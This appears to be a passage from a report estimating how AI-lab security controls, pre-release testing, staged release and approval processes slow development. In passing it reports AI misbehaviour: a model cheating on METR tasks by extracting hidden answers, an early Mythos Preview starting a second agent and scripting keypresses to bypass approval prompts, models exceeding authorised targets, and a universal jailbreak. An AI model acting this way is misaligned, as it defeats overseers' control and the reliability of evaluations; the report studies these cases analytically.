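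The number of papers per dollar also measures expense, not time. A laboratory that spends five times as much on each paper may still finish its experiments as quickly as before. An AI company that cites the study as evidence of a fivefold slowdown therefore wrongly attributes the whole fall in papers per dollar to security and mistakes the higher cost for delay.

### Need-to-know rules in the Manhattan Project

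Need-to-know rules let people see only the information their own job requires. They slow research when one team repeats another's failed experiment, or when nobody connects two results that belong together. General Leslie Groves, who ran the US atomic bomb project during the Second World War, considered such rules central to security. He also thought they sped up work by keeping scientists on their own tasks rather than indulging their curiosity about everyone else's.

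The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked on the project in Chicago, thought the opposite. He complained during the war that the rules kept scientists from discussing problems they needed to solve together. After the war he told Congress that the rules had delayed the realisation that the project could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because people in different compartments each had half of the argument.

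At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientific staff could discuss the whole project. Groves accepted it reluctantly and kept the site cut off from the outside world. The physicist Edward Condon, who came to help run the laboratory, still found the security rules so restrictive that he left after about six weeks. The openness also helped Klaus Fuchs, a spy on the staff who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

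Groves and Szilard did not measure how dividing information affected the work, but Richard Feynman gave figures for one group at Los Alamos. He supervised young technicians who did calculations on punched-card machines. At first nobody told them what the numbers were for, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the project, they finished nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. According to Feynman, they began inventing better methods and working at night without supervision.

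The comparison exaggerates the effect of telling the technicians the project's purpose. They had also become more experienced, Feynman had taken charge of the group, and they had learned to run several problems through the machines at once. Feynman was also telling the story decades later. But the better methods came partly from people who now understood the goal, and a record of hours spent on security would not have shown that those methods were missing before. Hiding a project's purpose from the people working on it may slow them more than hiding other teams' results.

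### Secrecy orders on wartime inventions

The economist Daniel Gross has better data from the same war. In a study first published in 2019, he examined about 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret. The orders stopped the patent office from processing an application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. They were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the government lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended.

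Gross compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones that the patent office handled normally. He also compared changes in firms' patenting between the affected fields and other fields. Firms moved away from the fields where they had received orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made it harder to sell products based on the inventions, and other inventors built less on the secret inventions. The orders did seem to keep sensitive technology out of public view.

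Gross's study is stronger evidence than Szilard's complaint because it has thousands of cases and a comparison group. But it measures patenting, which can fall because firms choose to protect their ideas in other ways. The orders also hid inventions from other firms, not from colleagues, so they resemble an AI company that stops publishing more than one that restricts what its own staff can share with each other. A company that stops publishing slows its rivals, and slows itself mainly because it misses the improvements outsiders would have made to its ideas.

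### Protecting research ideas at AI companies

AI companies already limit which staff have access to some projects. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI used a system of "tents", or groups of staff cleared for particular sensitive projects. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the tent before discussing the model in a shared office. One person familiar with the system said that it was very strict at first, giving people access to either everything or nothing, but later became more selective. The article didn't estimate how much time was lost.

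RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five insight security levels (ISLs), each aimed at the same attackers as the corresponding RAND level for model weights. The framework covers techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, from a new model design to a better way of cleaning data. A single idea may exist in code, documents, messages and dozens of people's memories at once. The experts RAND consulted worried most about people, including staff who accidentally reveal things at conferences or parties.

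RAND therefore relies mainly on dividing information:

| Level | How the company divides its research |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, with lists of approved people and software that enforces them |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, so even a privileged user in one can't read another |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

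Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the measures up to ISL2 impose little burden and many companies may already use them. The constraints become noticeable at ISL3, though defence contractors and other security-conscious firms already work under similar ones. They expect the rules at ISL4 and ISL5 to change how a company operates, with limits on travel, publication, social media and remote work. They also expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply here than it does when protecting model weights, because the rules have to cover people's conversations and documents.

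These are expert judgements, and RAND attaches no percentages to them. The 20 experts disagreed more about whether the protection was worth the burden than about how large the burden was. Only one of them had AI research listed as an area of expertise. The others came mostly from security and related fields, so they are a better guide to what would stop a thief than to how much restricting conversations between researchers slows their work.

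The rule against belonging to two compartments would probably slow research most, because someone has to know about both a new model design and a new training method to combine them. If a company divides 100 researchers at random into five equal compartments, any two of them have a 19% chance of being in the same one. A sensible company would draw the boundaries around existing teams, so most useful conversations would still happen. Below ISL5 it could also let a few senior people belong to several compartments, though at ISL4 RAND wants no single person to have access to all of the company's ideas. Those few people would have to notice connections between the teams' work.

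AI assistants make it harder to keep information divided between teams. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal one team's secrets to another. At ISL4 the framework also allows only assistants that run locally. A company would have to give each compartment its own copy of the assistant, which could no longer tell a researcher that another team had already tried the same idea. As AI does more of the research, restricting the assistants' access to information may slow a company more than restricting what its staff can discuss.

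The slowdown a company should accept depends on how valuable its ideas are. RAND cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen technique that halves the requirement would therefore save a rival about eight months of average progress. If compartments make development 10% slower, the company would take nearly seven years to lose that much time. This favours compartments for a few large discoveries, but not for the many small ones that rivals will soon find anyway.

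### Monitoring staff

Insider monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, such as an engineer downloading thousands of files at night. It takes little staff time when nothing is flagged. False alarms cause delays, and staff who dislike being watched may work less well or leave.

Two reviews of earlier studies suggest that monitoring has little effect on how well people work. In 2022 Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar combined 70 samples and found a correlation of −0.01 between electronic monitoring and performance, effectively zero. Monitored workers reported slightly less job satisfaction (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11), with monitoring accounting for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. In 2023 Daniel Ravid and colleagues analysed 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and also found no evidence that monitoring improved performance.

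Both reviews mainly cover employers' monitoring of how hard people work. Researchers may object less to software that looks only for theft, or more if it reads their private messages. In the 2022 review, monitored workers also behaved slightly worse towards their employers (0.09), for example by breaking rules or wasting time. If monitoring causes such behaviour, a very intrusive system could add to the insider risk it is meant to reduce. Officials at the pathogen laboratories told Berger and colleagues that researchers resented yearly psychological assessments, but the officials hadn't seen anyone leave the programme to avoid them.

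The time lost to false alarms is easier to estimate. Suppose a system watches 1,000 staff and wrongly freezes 1% of their accounts each day. If security staff restore each account in four working hours, the company loses 40 of its 8,000 daily working hours, or 0.5%. If each case takes a week, it loses 5%. A company can therefore keep the overhead small by restoring accounts quickly, even if the system makes many mistakes.

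The US government now checks cleared people continuously instead of every few years, and the alerts have outpaced the staff who handle them. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the backlog of alerts needing investigation tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors told officials that people with an open alert usually keep working but can get stuck when they try to move to a new project, and that nobody gives them a deadline for resolving it. Weak controls can also cause delays. Los Alamos stopped work in 2004 after a security lapse, a case covered under "Adding security early or stopping work to add it later".

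### Two-person approval

Two-person approval stops an employee from changing important code or copying the weights alone. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the second person. Large software companies have measured this wait, because they already require a colleague to review code for mistakes.

In 2018 Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues studied code review at Google, where nearly every change needs a reviewer. The median change completed the review process in under four hours. Developers submitted about three changes a week and spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing other people's changes. Earlier studies of other projects, including several at Microsoft, had found median approval times of roughly 15 to 20 hours. Google's changes were small and usually needed only one reviewer, which helps explain the difference.

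If a Google developer wastes a tenth of each four-hour wait, they lose about 1.2 hours a week over three changes. Adding the 3.2 hours of reviewing gives 4.4 hours, or 11% of a 40-hour week. Very little of that time is due to security, because the company would review code anyway to catch bugs. Security adds the work of making review impossible to skip and of checking for sabotage as well as mistakes. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that new review rules did not significantly reduce its engineering speed.

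Companies can also shorten the wait for review. In a randomised experiment in 2022, Meta tested a program that reminded reviewers about changes that had been waiting too long. It cut average review time by about 7% and the number of changes waiting more than three days by about 12%. These figures are for reviews by a colleague who knows the code. The section "Releasing in stages and requiring approvals" covers approval by an outside board.

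These measurements were all made before AI wrote most of the code at leading AI companies. If people had to review eight times as much code at the old rate, Google's 3.2 hours a week would become nearly 26. A company can have a second AI model do most of the review, which is fast but offers less protection if both models share a flaw or an attacker has tampered with both. It could limit the delay by requiring human approval only for the most sensitive code, such as the code for systems that guard the weights or launch large training runs.

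Requests to use the weights directly are much rarer than code changes. If 50 people each make two requests a week, and each request takes ten minutes of the approver's time and wastes 20 minutes of the requester's, the total is 50 hours a week. In a company with 1,000 researchers, that is about 0.1% of their time. Anthropic included two-person approval for access to weights in the safeguards it introduced in May 2025.

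### Controls that companies could adopt cheaply

An AI company could require two-person approval for weights and critical code almost at once, since the staff and most of the software are already in place. Monitoring for theft also causes little delay if someone is always available to unlock accounts. Need-to-know lists for a few important projects would add little delay as long as everyone on a project can still discuss all of it, as they could at Los Alamos. Private vetting before a new employee's first day takes a few weeks at most, and the company can do much of it while the person works out their notice elsewhere.

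Strict compartments and government clearances slow development much more. A company could limit the slowdown by requiring clearances only for the few dozen people who can copy the weights or change the systems that protect them. Requiring them for all researchers would exclude most foreign nationals, because US clearances normally go only to citizens.

The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 37% of the top AI researchers working at US institutions had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Some of those who studied abroad have since become US citizens, and the figures cover universities as well as companies, so a citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than 63% of a typical company's researchers, but it could easily exclude a third. US law also generally stops employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless another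 law or a government contract requires it. A company might therefore need the government's help to impose such a rule.

Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers are not citizens, and the company can recruit 300 citizens a year. Replacing the 400 would take 16 months, and the last recruits would wait another eight months for their clearances. The company would therefore need two years to return to its original size, assuming it could find 400 citizens with the right skills. The dismissed researchers could meanwhile join rivals, including foreign ones, and use what they remembered there.

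## Testing models before release

Vetting and access rules slow work throughout a project, while most testing happens at the end, when customers are waiting for a finished model. Running the tests costs a frontier developer very little, and much of the testing period can overlap with other work. The longest delays come from serious faults that testers find late and from experiments with human volunteers, which can take longer than the time between model releases.

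### The cost of running tests

Many evaluations now give a model a long task, such as repairing software, and let it run commands and use tools until it finishes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost at $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. Testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs about $800.

Longer tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, whose problems include images, costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average cost of $13 for its cheapest benchmark, but the team skipped one web-browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build interactive simulations from videos, estimates that testing nine systems on 222 tasks takes $9,700 in fees, 1,044 hours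 of agent time and 286 hours on a graphics chip.

These sums may strain a university's budget, but not a frontier developer's. Suppose a company runs 100 tests on each of 50 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), and each test costs $10,000 per checkpoint. The total is $50 million, or 1% of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The company would also pay less than the public price to run its own model.

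Published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run as $41.76, not the published $489.29. The two calculations used different methods to count text the system had already processed and stored.

Tests take little calendar time if they can run side by side. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports on 384 runs, each with a limit of eight hours. Run one after another, they could take up to 128 days, but with enough computers they would all finish within eight hours.

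Outside testers often can't run many tests at once. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that they often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. At eight hours each, 384 runs would take 13 days if the limit allowed ten at a time, but one day if it allowed 150. A company can therefore shorten outside testing considerably by lending the testers more chips for a short time.

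### Staff time and harder tests

Staff have to design the tests, read what the model did and decide whether a surprising score is real. Companies rarely publish how many hours this takes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of public statements about testing, reports that Microsoft had more than 70 experts try to make GPT-5 misbehave over several weeks. If they had all worked full time for three weeks, that would be about four years of work for one person. Most of them probably worked part-time, and they were not OpenAI staff.

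Testing by outside groups still takes some of the developer's time. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff.

Building a test can cost far more than running it. Many models now score so highly on existing cybersecurity tests that evaluators need harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty.

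Spending on outside evaluation is growing quickly. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, some of which will pay for other research. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's share is less than 1% of its cash. These figures are budgets rather than measured costs of testing.

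### Testing windows since GPT-4

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

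The comparison probably overstates how much testing time fell. OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4 included training the model to behave better as well as testing it, while most later figures are for the time one group of testers had with a model. The table uses figures from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | Testers | Time with the model before release |
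|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

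An AI model did much of the research for this collection, and a person spot-checked it. The collection leaves out every model whose developer did not disclose a testing period, so it may not be typical of the industry. The GPT-4o figure is inferred from the dates of a longer testing programme, and individual testers may have had less time.

Subject to those cautions, testing windows fluctuated rather than shrinking steadily. They were already down to about a week in late 2024, got longer for GPT-5 and then became short again. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

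Some testers get no access to a model before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, although similar US organisations could. The US government had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It dropped that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

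### What a short window reveals

The length of a testing window reflects how long a company was willing to wait. If testers needed longer, an estimate based on recent windows will understate how much thorough testing would delay a release.

There is some evidence that outside testers had too little time with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, declined to formally assess the model because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most test methods and serious risks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with the model, or 15% of that. The 20-day figure is an expert judgement, and better automation could reduce the time needed.

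More time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with unusually good access, including the model's private written reasoning and a version with fewer restrictions. METR wanted to find how long a software task could take a person before the model's success rate fell to half. But the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden answers, more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way.

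METR's estimate was about 11 hours (interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it left out the attempts that involved cheating. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Longer tasks that are harder to cheat on would probably have helped more than another week with the same tasks, and METR could prepare them before the next model arrives.

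### A release schedule with numbers

Testing delays a release only when it takes longer than everything else the company has to do before launch. Consider the end of the 40-week project described earlier, which set aside two weeks for the company's own tests. Training ends on day 0, and all the days below are working days. Engineers need 15 days to build the model into a product. The company's tests take 10 days, five of which go on people grading results. Outside testers start on day 0 and take 20 days. Managers then need two days to consider the findings, so

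release day = the larger of P and (L + 2)

where P is the time needed for product work and L is the day on which the last test ends. The model comes out on day 22. It could have come out on day 15 without any testing, so testing delays the release by seven days. The company's own tests add nothing to this delay because they finish on day 10, while engineers are still working on the product.

Each row below changes one part of that plan.

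| Plan | Release day | Delay from testing |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 22 | 7 days |
| Outside testers start 12 days before training ends | 15 | None |
| Automated graders save four days of the company's own testing | 22 | 7 days |
| Outside testers find a serious fault on day 20 | 32 | 17 days |

Starting outside testing early removes the delay, even though the testers work just as long. They spend 12 days on an early checkpoint and eight on the finished model. Late training can change the model's behaviour, so they have to repeat their most important tests at the end.

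Automated graders save staff time but don't bring the release forward, because the company's own tests weren't delaying it. They would help speed up the release if the outside testers used them too. Graders can make mistakes, so people would still need to check a sample.

The late fault takes five days to fix and five to retest, and the decision then takes two more. Skipping the retest would bring the release forward to day 27, but nobody would know whether the fix had worked. If the outside testers had started early and found the fault on their 20th day of work, they would have found it on day 8. The company could then have fixed the fault, retested the model and released it on day 20, only five days late.

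OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. The six hours therefore cover the time taken to find the fault, without the time needed to confirm that it was fixed.

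### Tests before a company uses its own model

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release is a poor way to make AI safer, because development and internal use continue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that a misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed wait before internal use. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime.

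The time lost depends on how much the new model would have helped:

lost time = X × (1 − 1 ÷ g)

where X is the length of the wait and g is the speed of research with the new model divided by the speed with the old one. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 10-day wait costs about one day of progress and a 90-day wait costs about eight. If it makes research 50% faster, a 90-day wait costs 30 days. Because the wait applies to each checkpoint, a late fix that changes the weights would start it again. The best available value for g would come from the company's own measurements, but none of the proposals for a wait includes one.

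Outside evaluators could also work alongside training instead of delaying a finished model. OpenAI promised this in September 2026 but named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic's agreement with Accenture would give evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training. In December, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

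Evaluators who only observe and report should delay development very little, apart from the time staff spend answering their questions. They could delay it much more if they had the power to stop a training run. Regular reviews can also avoid a wait before launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month assessment. METR reviewed how the developers were using AI internally during that month, so no release had to wait for its conclusions.

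### Laboratory trials with novices

Some tests are slow because they measure how well people perform. To learn whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon, researchers can give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. A test of written planning can still be quick. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

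Laboratory work takes much longer because volunteers have to learn techniques, grow cells and repeat failed experiments. Hong and colleagues ran one such trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices did tasks related to producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

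The trial took about eight months from start to publication. OpenAI and Anthropic released several new models in that time, so a company that waited for a trial of each model would fall far behind its rivals. The company would also have struggled to learn much from this trial, because so few people in either group finished. Detecting a doubling in the share who finish, from 6% to 12%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 700 volunteers. A larger trial need not last longer if enough laboratories are available, but it would cost much more.

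Companies can avoid the wait by adding safeguards before they know whether a model needs them. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological misuse was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The safeguards may therefore have been unnecessary, but they let Anthropic release the model without waiting to find out.

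A company could run one trial a year and use quicker tests to judge whether newer models are much more capable than the one in the trial. Releases would then not have to wait for a trial. This approach works less well when models improve quickly, because a reassuring result soon stops applying to new models.

### Whether testing pays for itself

Testing can save time if it catches a fault that would have taken longer to deal with later. In the simplest case, it pays for itself when

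p × H > T

where p is the chance that testing catches a serious fault, H is the extra time the company would lose if the fault came to light after release, and T is the delay from testing. If testing delays a release by seven days and a missed fault would cost 35, testing pays for itself when p is above 20%. If the tests run alongside other work and cause no delay, almost any chance of catching a fault is enough.

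The GPT-5.5 jailbreak supports this case, since six hours of expert work revealed a fault that attackers could otherwise have used after release. Longer tests can also find dangers that short ones miss. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because the model could carry out cyberattacks (The Next Web, 2026). "Releasing in stages and requiring approvals" covers restricted releases, and "Adding security early or stopping work to add it later" covers pauses that followed test results.

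Testing can also lead to improvements in the next model. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. The change could also have come from training improvements unrelated to the test.

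Testing does not always save time, because a badly isolated test can cause the sort of delay that testing is supposed to prevent. The Hugging Face breach happened during safety testing, and OpenAI built the relevant test only afterwards. Investigating the breach took computing power and probably research time.

Older evidence from software engineering is also mixed. Engineers often assume that a fault becomes much harder to fix the later they find it. In 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues found no consistent sign of this effect in 171 software projects. Those projects used a disciplined development process, which may have kept late faults manageable. AI developers have a clearer reason to expect late faults to take longer to fix, because fixing one may mean repeating weeks of training. It is an open question whether it usually does, but developers could find out by recording when they found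 each fault, how long it took to fix and which training they had to repeat.

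## Releasing in stages and requiring approvals

Even thorough testing misses some faults, so many developers release a product in stages. Some also require a person or board outside the team to approve each release. Staged release mainly delays customers' access and has little effect on research if the company's own staff get the product early. Approvals can delay a release for much longer than the review itself takes, because finished work has to wait for a reviewer.

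### Staged release in ordinary software

When engineers change a large online service, they often send the new version to about 1% of users first. Monitoring software compares its crashes, errors and response times with those of the old version, which everyone else is still using. If the new version does worse, the system switches those users back, usually within minutes. Otherwise it widens the release in steps, perhaps to 10%, then 50%, then everyone. With a day between steps, the last users get the update three days late, but the engineers lose almost no time because they have already started on the next change.

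In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and many needed repair by hand. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers, the number would have been closer to 85,000. The company has since started releasing updates of this kind in stages.

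AI developers usually give a new model to their own staff first, then to selected partners and finally to the public. They choose the early users because a random 1% of users could include an attacker, who needs only one account to misuse the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but attackers keep whatever they have already learned from it. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so the developer of an open model has to complete any staged release before publishing the weights.

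OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. He points out that OpenAI acted out of general caution, while Anthropic knew of a specific danger.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

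Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on testing the model, explains that the company therefore gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's frontier safety framework did not require these restrictions.

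| Date in 2026 | New users |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| 1 September | The public, through a later model with stricter safeguards |

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. According to an unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the later model Fable 5.1 is the same as the restricted Mythos 5.1 but refuses high-risk requests or hands them over. If Fable 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the public waited at most 21 weeks after the April announcement for a model of this kind.

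Some of the wait may have had little to do with Anthropic's own caution. Claims Journal (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House had opposed a plan to widen access. If that was the plan Anthropic carried out on 2 June, the objection could account for at least four of the eight weeks between the two groups of partners. The White House has since developed a voluntary framework for vetting models before release, but it doesn't plan to publish the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outsiders will therefore find it hard to separate government delays from the company's own.

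### The 24-hour review before internal use

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training showed it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review because it worried the model might damage the company's own systems. During the review, only a small group could use the model in tools that let it act by itself, such as the coding tool Claude Code.

Staff from several teams ran about a dozen checks at the same time. For example, they replayed a week of real requests from the company's programmers, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. Research leaders then considered a single recommendation before lifting the block.

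The one-day wait probably delayed progress by less than a day. By the formula in "Testing models before release", the delay is about a third of a day if the new model makes research 50% faster, and about a tenth of a day if it makes research 10% faster. The length of the wait was measured, but these speed-ups are assumed. The calculation also leaves out the time staff spent preparing and running the checks, which Anthropic did not report.

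The review found no evidence that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, but Anthropic acknowledges that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. In one case that monitoring later caught, the system refused to let an early version skip its approval prompts. The model then started a second agent with ordinary permissions and wrote a script that simulated the keypress that approved that agent's commands.

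Such behaviour is hard to find in a day because it is rare. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Testers need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000. Anthropic found clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, and at that rate testers would need about 1.5 million responses for the same chance of seeing it. The responses also need to come from long, varied tasks, which a small group of testers cannot produce quickly.

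Keeping the model from staff for another week would therefore have delayed research and still given testers far too few realistic cases. Anthropic could instead let 5% of its staff use a new model for a few days before the rest, as software companies do with their customers. It plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, rehearse it on earlier versions and run more tests inside the tools that staff use. These changes should improve the review without making it longer.

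### What the restriction slowed

The restricted release probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, because staff had the model six weeks before the announcement and used it widely. Anthropic also often gave the model more freedom than earlier models, with fewer human check-ins, according to a passage from the system card quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

Withholding the model from staff until 7 April as well would have slowed development far more. By the same formula, the loss would have been about four days of progress if the model made research 10% faster than its predecessor did, and two weeks if it made research 50% faster. A company that wants to protect its development speed should therefore keep the internal stage short, but it can let the public stage last much longer.

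Anthropic certainly lost some revenue, though it hasn't published an estimate. It has enough cash that the loss is unlikely to delay its next model.

Holding back a model can even speed up research, because it can free chips that would have served customers. In the reference case described earlier, moving five percentage points of computing power from customers to capability research would give that research 10% more computing power. Research would not get this increase if the company used the chips to serve an older model instead.

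Limiting Mythos Preview to fifty organisations working on cybersecurity did more harm to user feedback, because their use can show whether the model finds software flaws but reveals little about how it handles medical questions or school essays. Anthropic could learn some of this from its staff and from customers of its other models. Outside safety researchers lost more than Anthropic did, since most of them had no substitute for the model. The restriction may also have slowed rival developers, who could not use Mythos Preview to write their own code.

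### Approval boards in software companies

Many large organisations require a board, usually called a change advisory board, to approve important changes to their software. Its members typically come from other teams and may meet only every week or two. DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes fail.

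In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the slowest, least reliable group. DORA found no evidence that these approvals were associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group.

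Teams that frequently released small changes also tended to have fewer failures. In *State Of Dev Ops Report*, the software engineer Fowler summarises results showing that the best teams released changes many times a day and fewer than 15% of those changes failed. The weakest teams took months to release a change, and between 46% and 60% of their changes failed.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* gives a plausible explanation. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release many at once. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. A release of ten changes has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a release of 50 has a 64% chance. Grouping changes doesn't alter the total number of faults, but when a release of 50 fails, engineers have to search 50 changes to find the cause, and rolling back the release also removes the changes that worked.

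These survey correlations don't show that boards cause failures or delays. The failures may have come first, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. Banks and hospitals are also more likely to have both strict approval rules and old systems that are hard to change. If an organisation's changes were riskier to begin with, its board might even prevent some failures and still leave it with a failure rate no lower than that of other organisations.

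The book *Accelerate* (2018), which drew on earlier DORA surveys, went further and called approval by an outside body "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). Survey correlations cannot support such a strong claim. Forrester's own survey, reported in *The New Change Management*, had a more mixed result. Effective change management was associated with much better availability, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not.

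Records from financial firms are consistent with boards stopping few changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined about a million changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major ones they reviewed, according to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on software engineering. Some boards rejected nothing in 2019. If a board takes a week and rejects 5% of changes, it delays 20 changes by a week for every one it stops. That delay may be worthwhile for a change that could shut down a payment system, but not for a new button. A board that rejects few changes may still be useful, since teams may prepare more carefully when they expect a review.

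These findings apply best to AI companies' ordinary code, such as the software that schedules experiments. A colleague can usually approve that code within a day, as "Vetting staff, dividing information and watching insiders" describes, and automated tests can catch many mistakes. A new frontier model is harder to divide into small releases because its abilities arrive together, but a company can still make frequent small changes to the model's filters, its permissions and who can use it.

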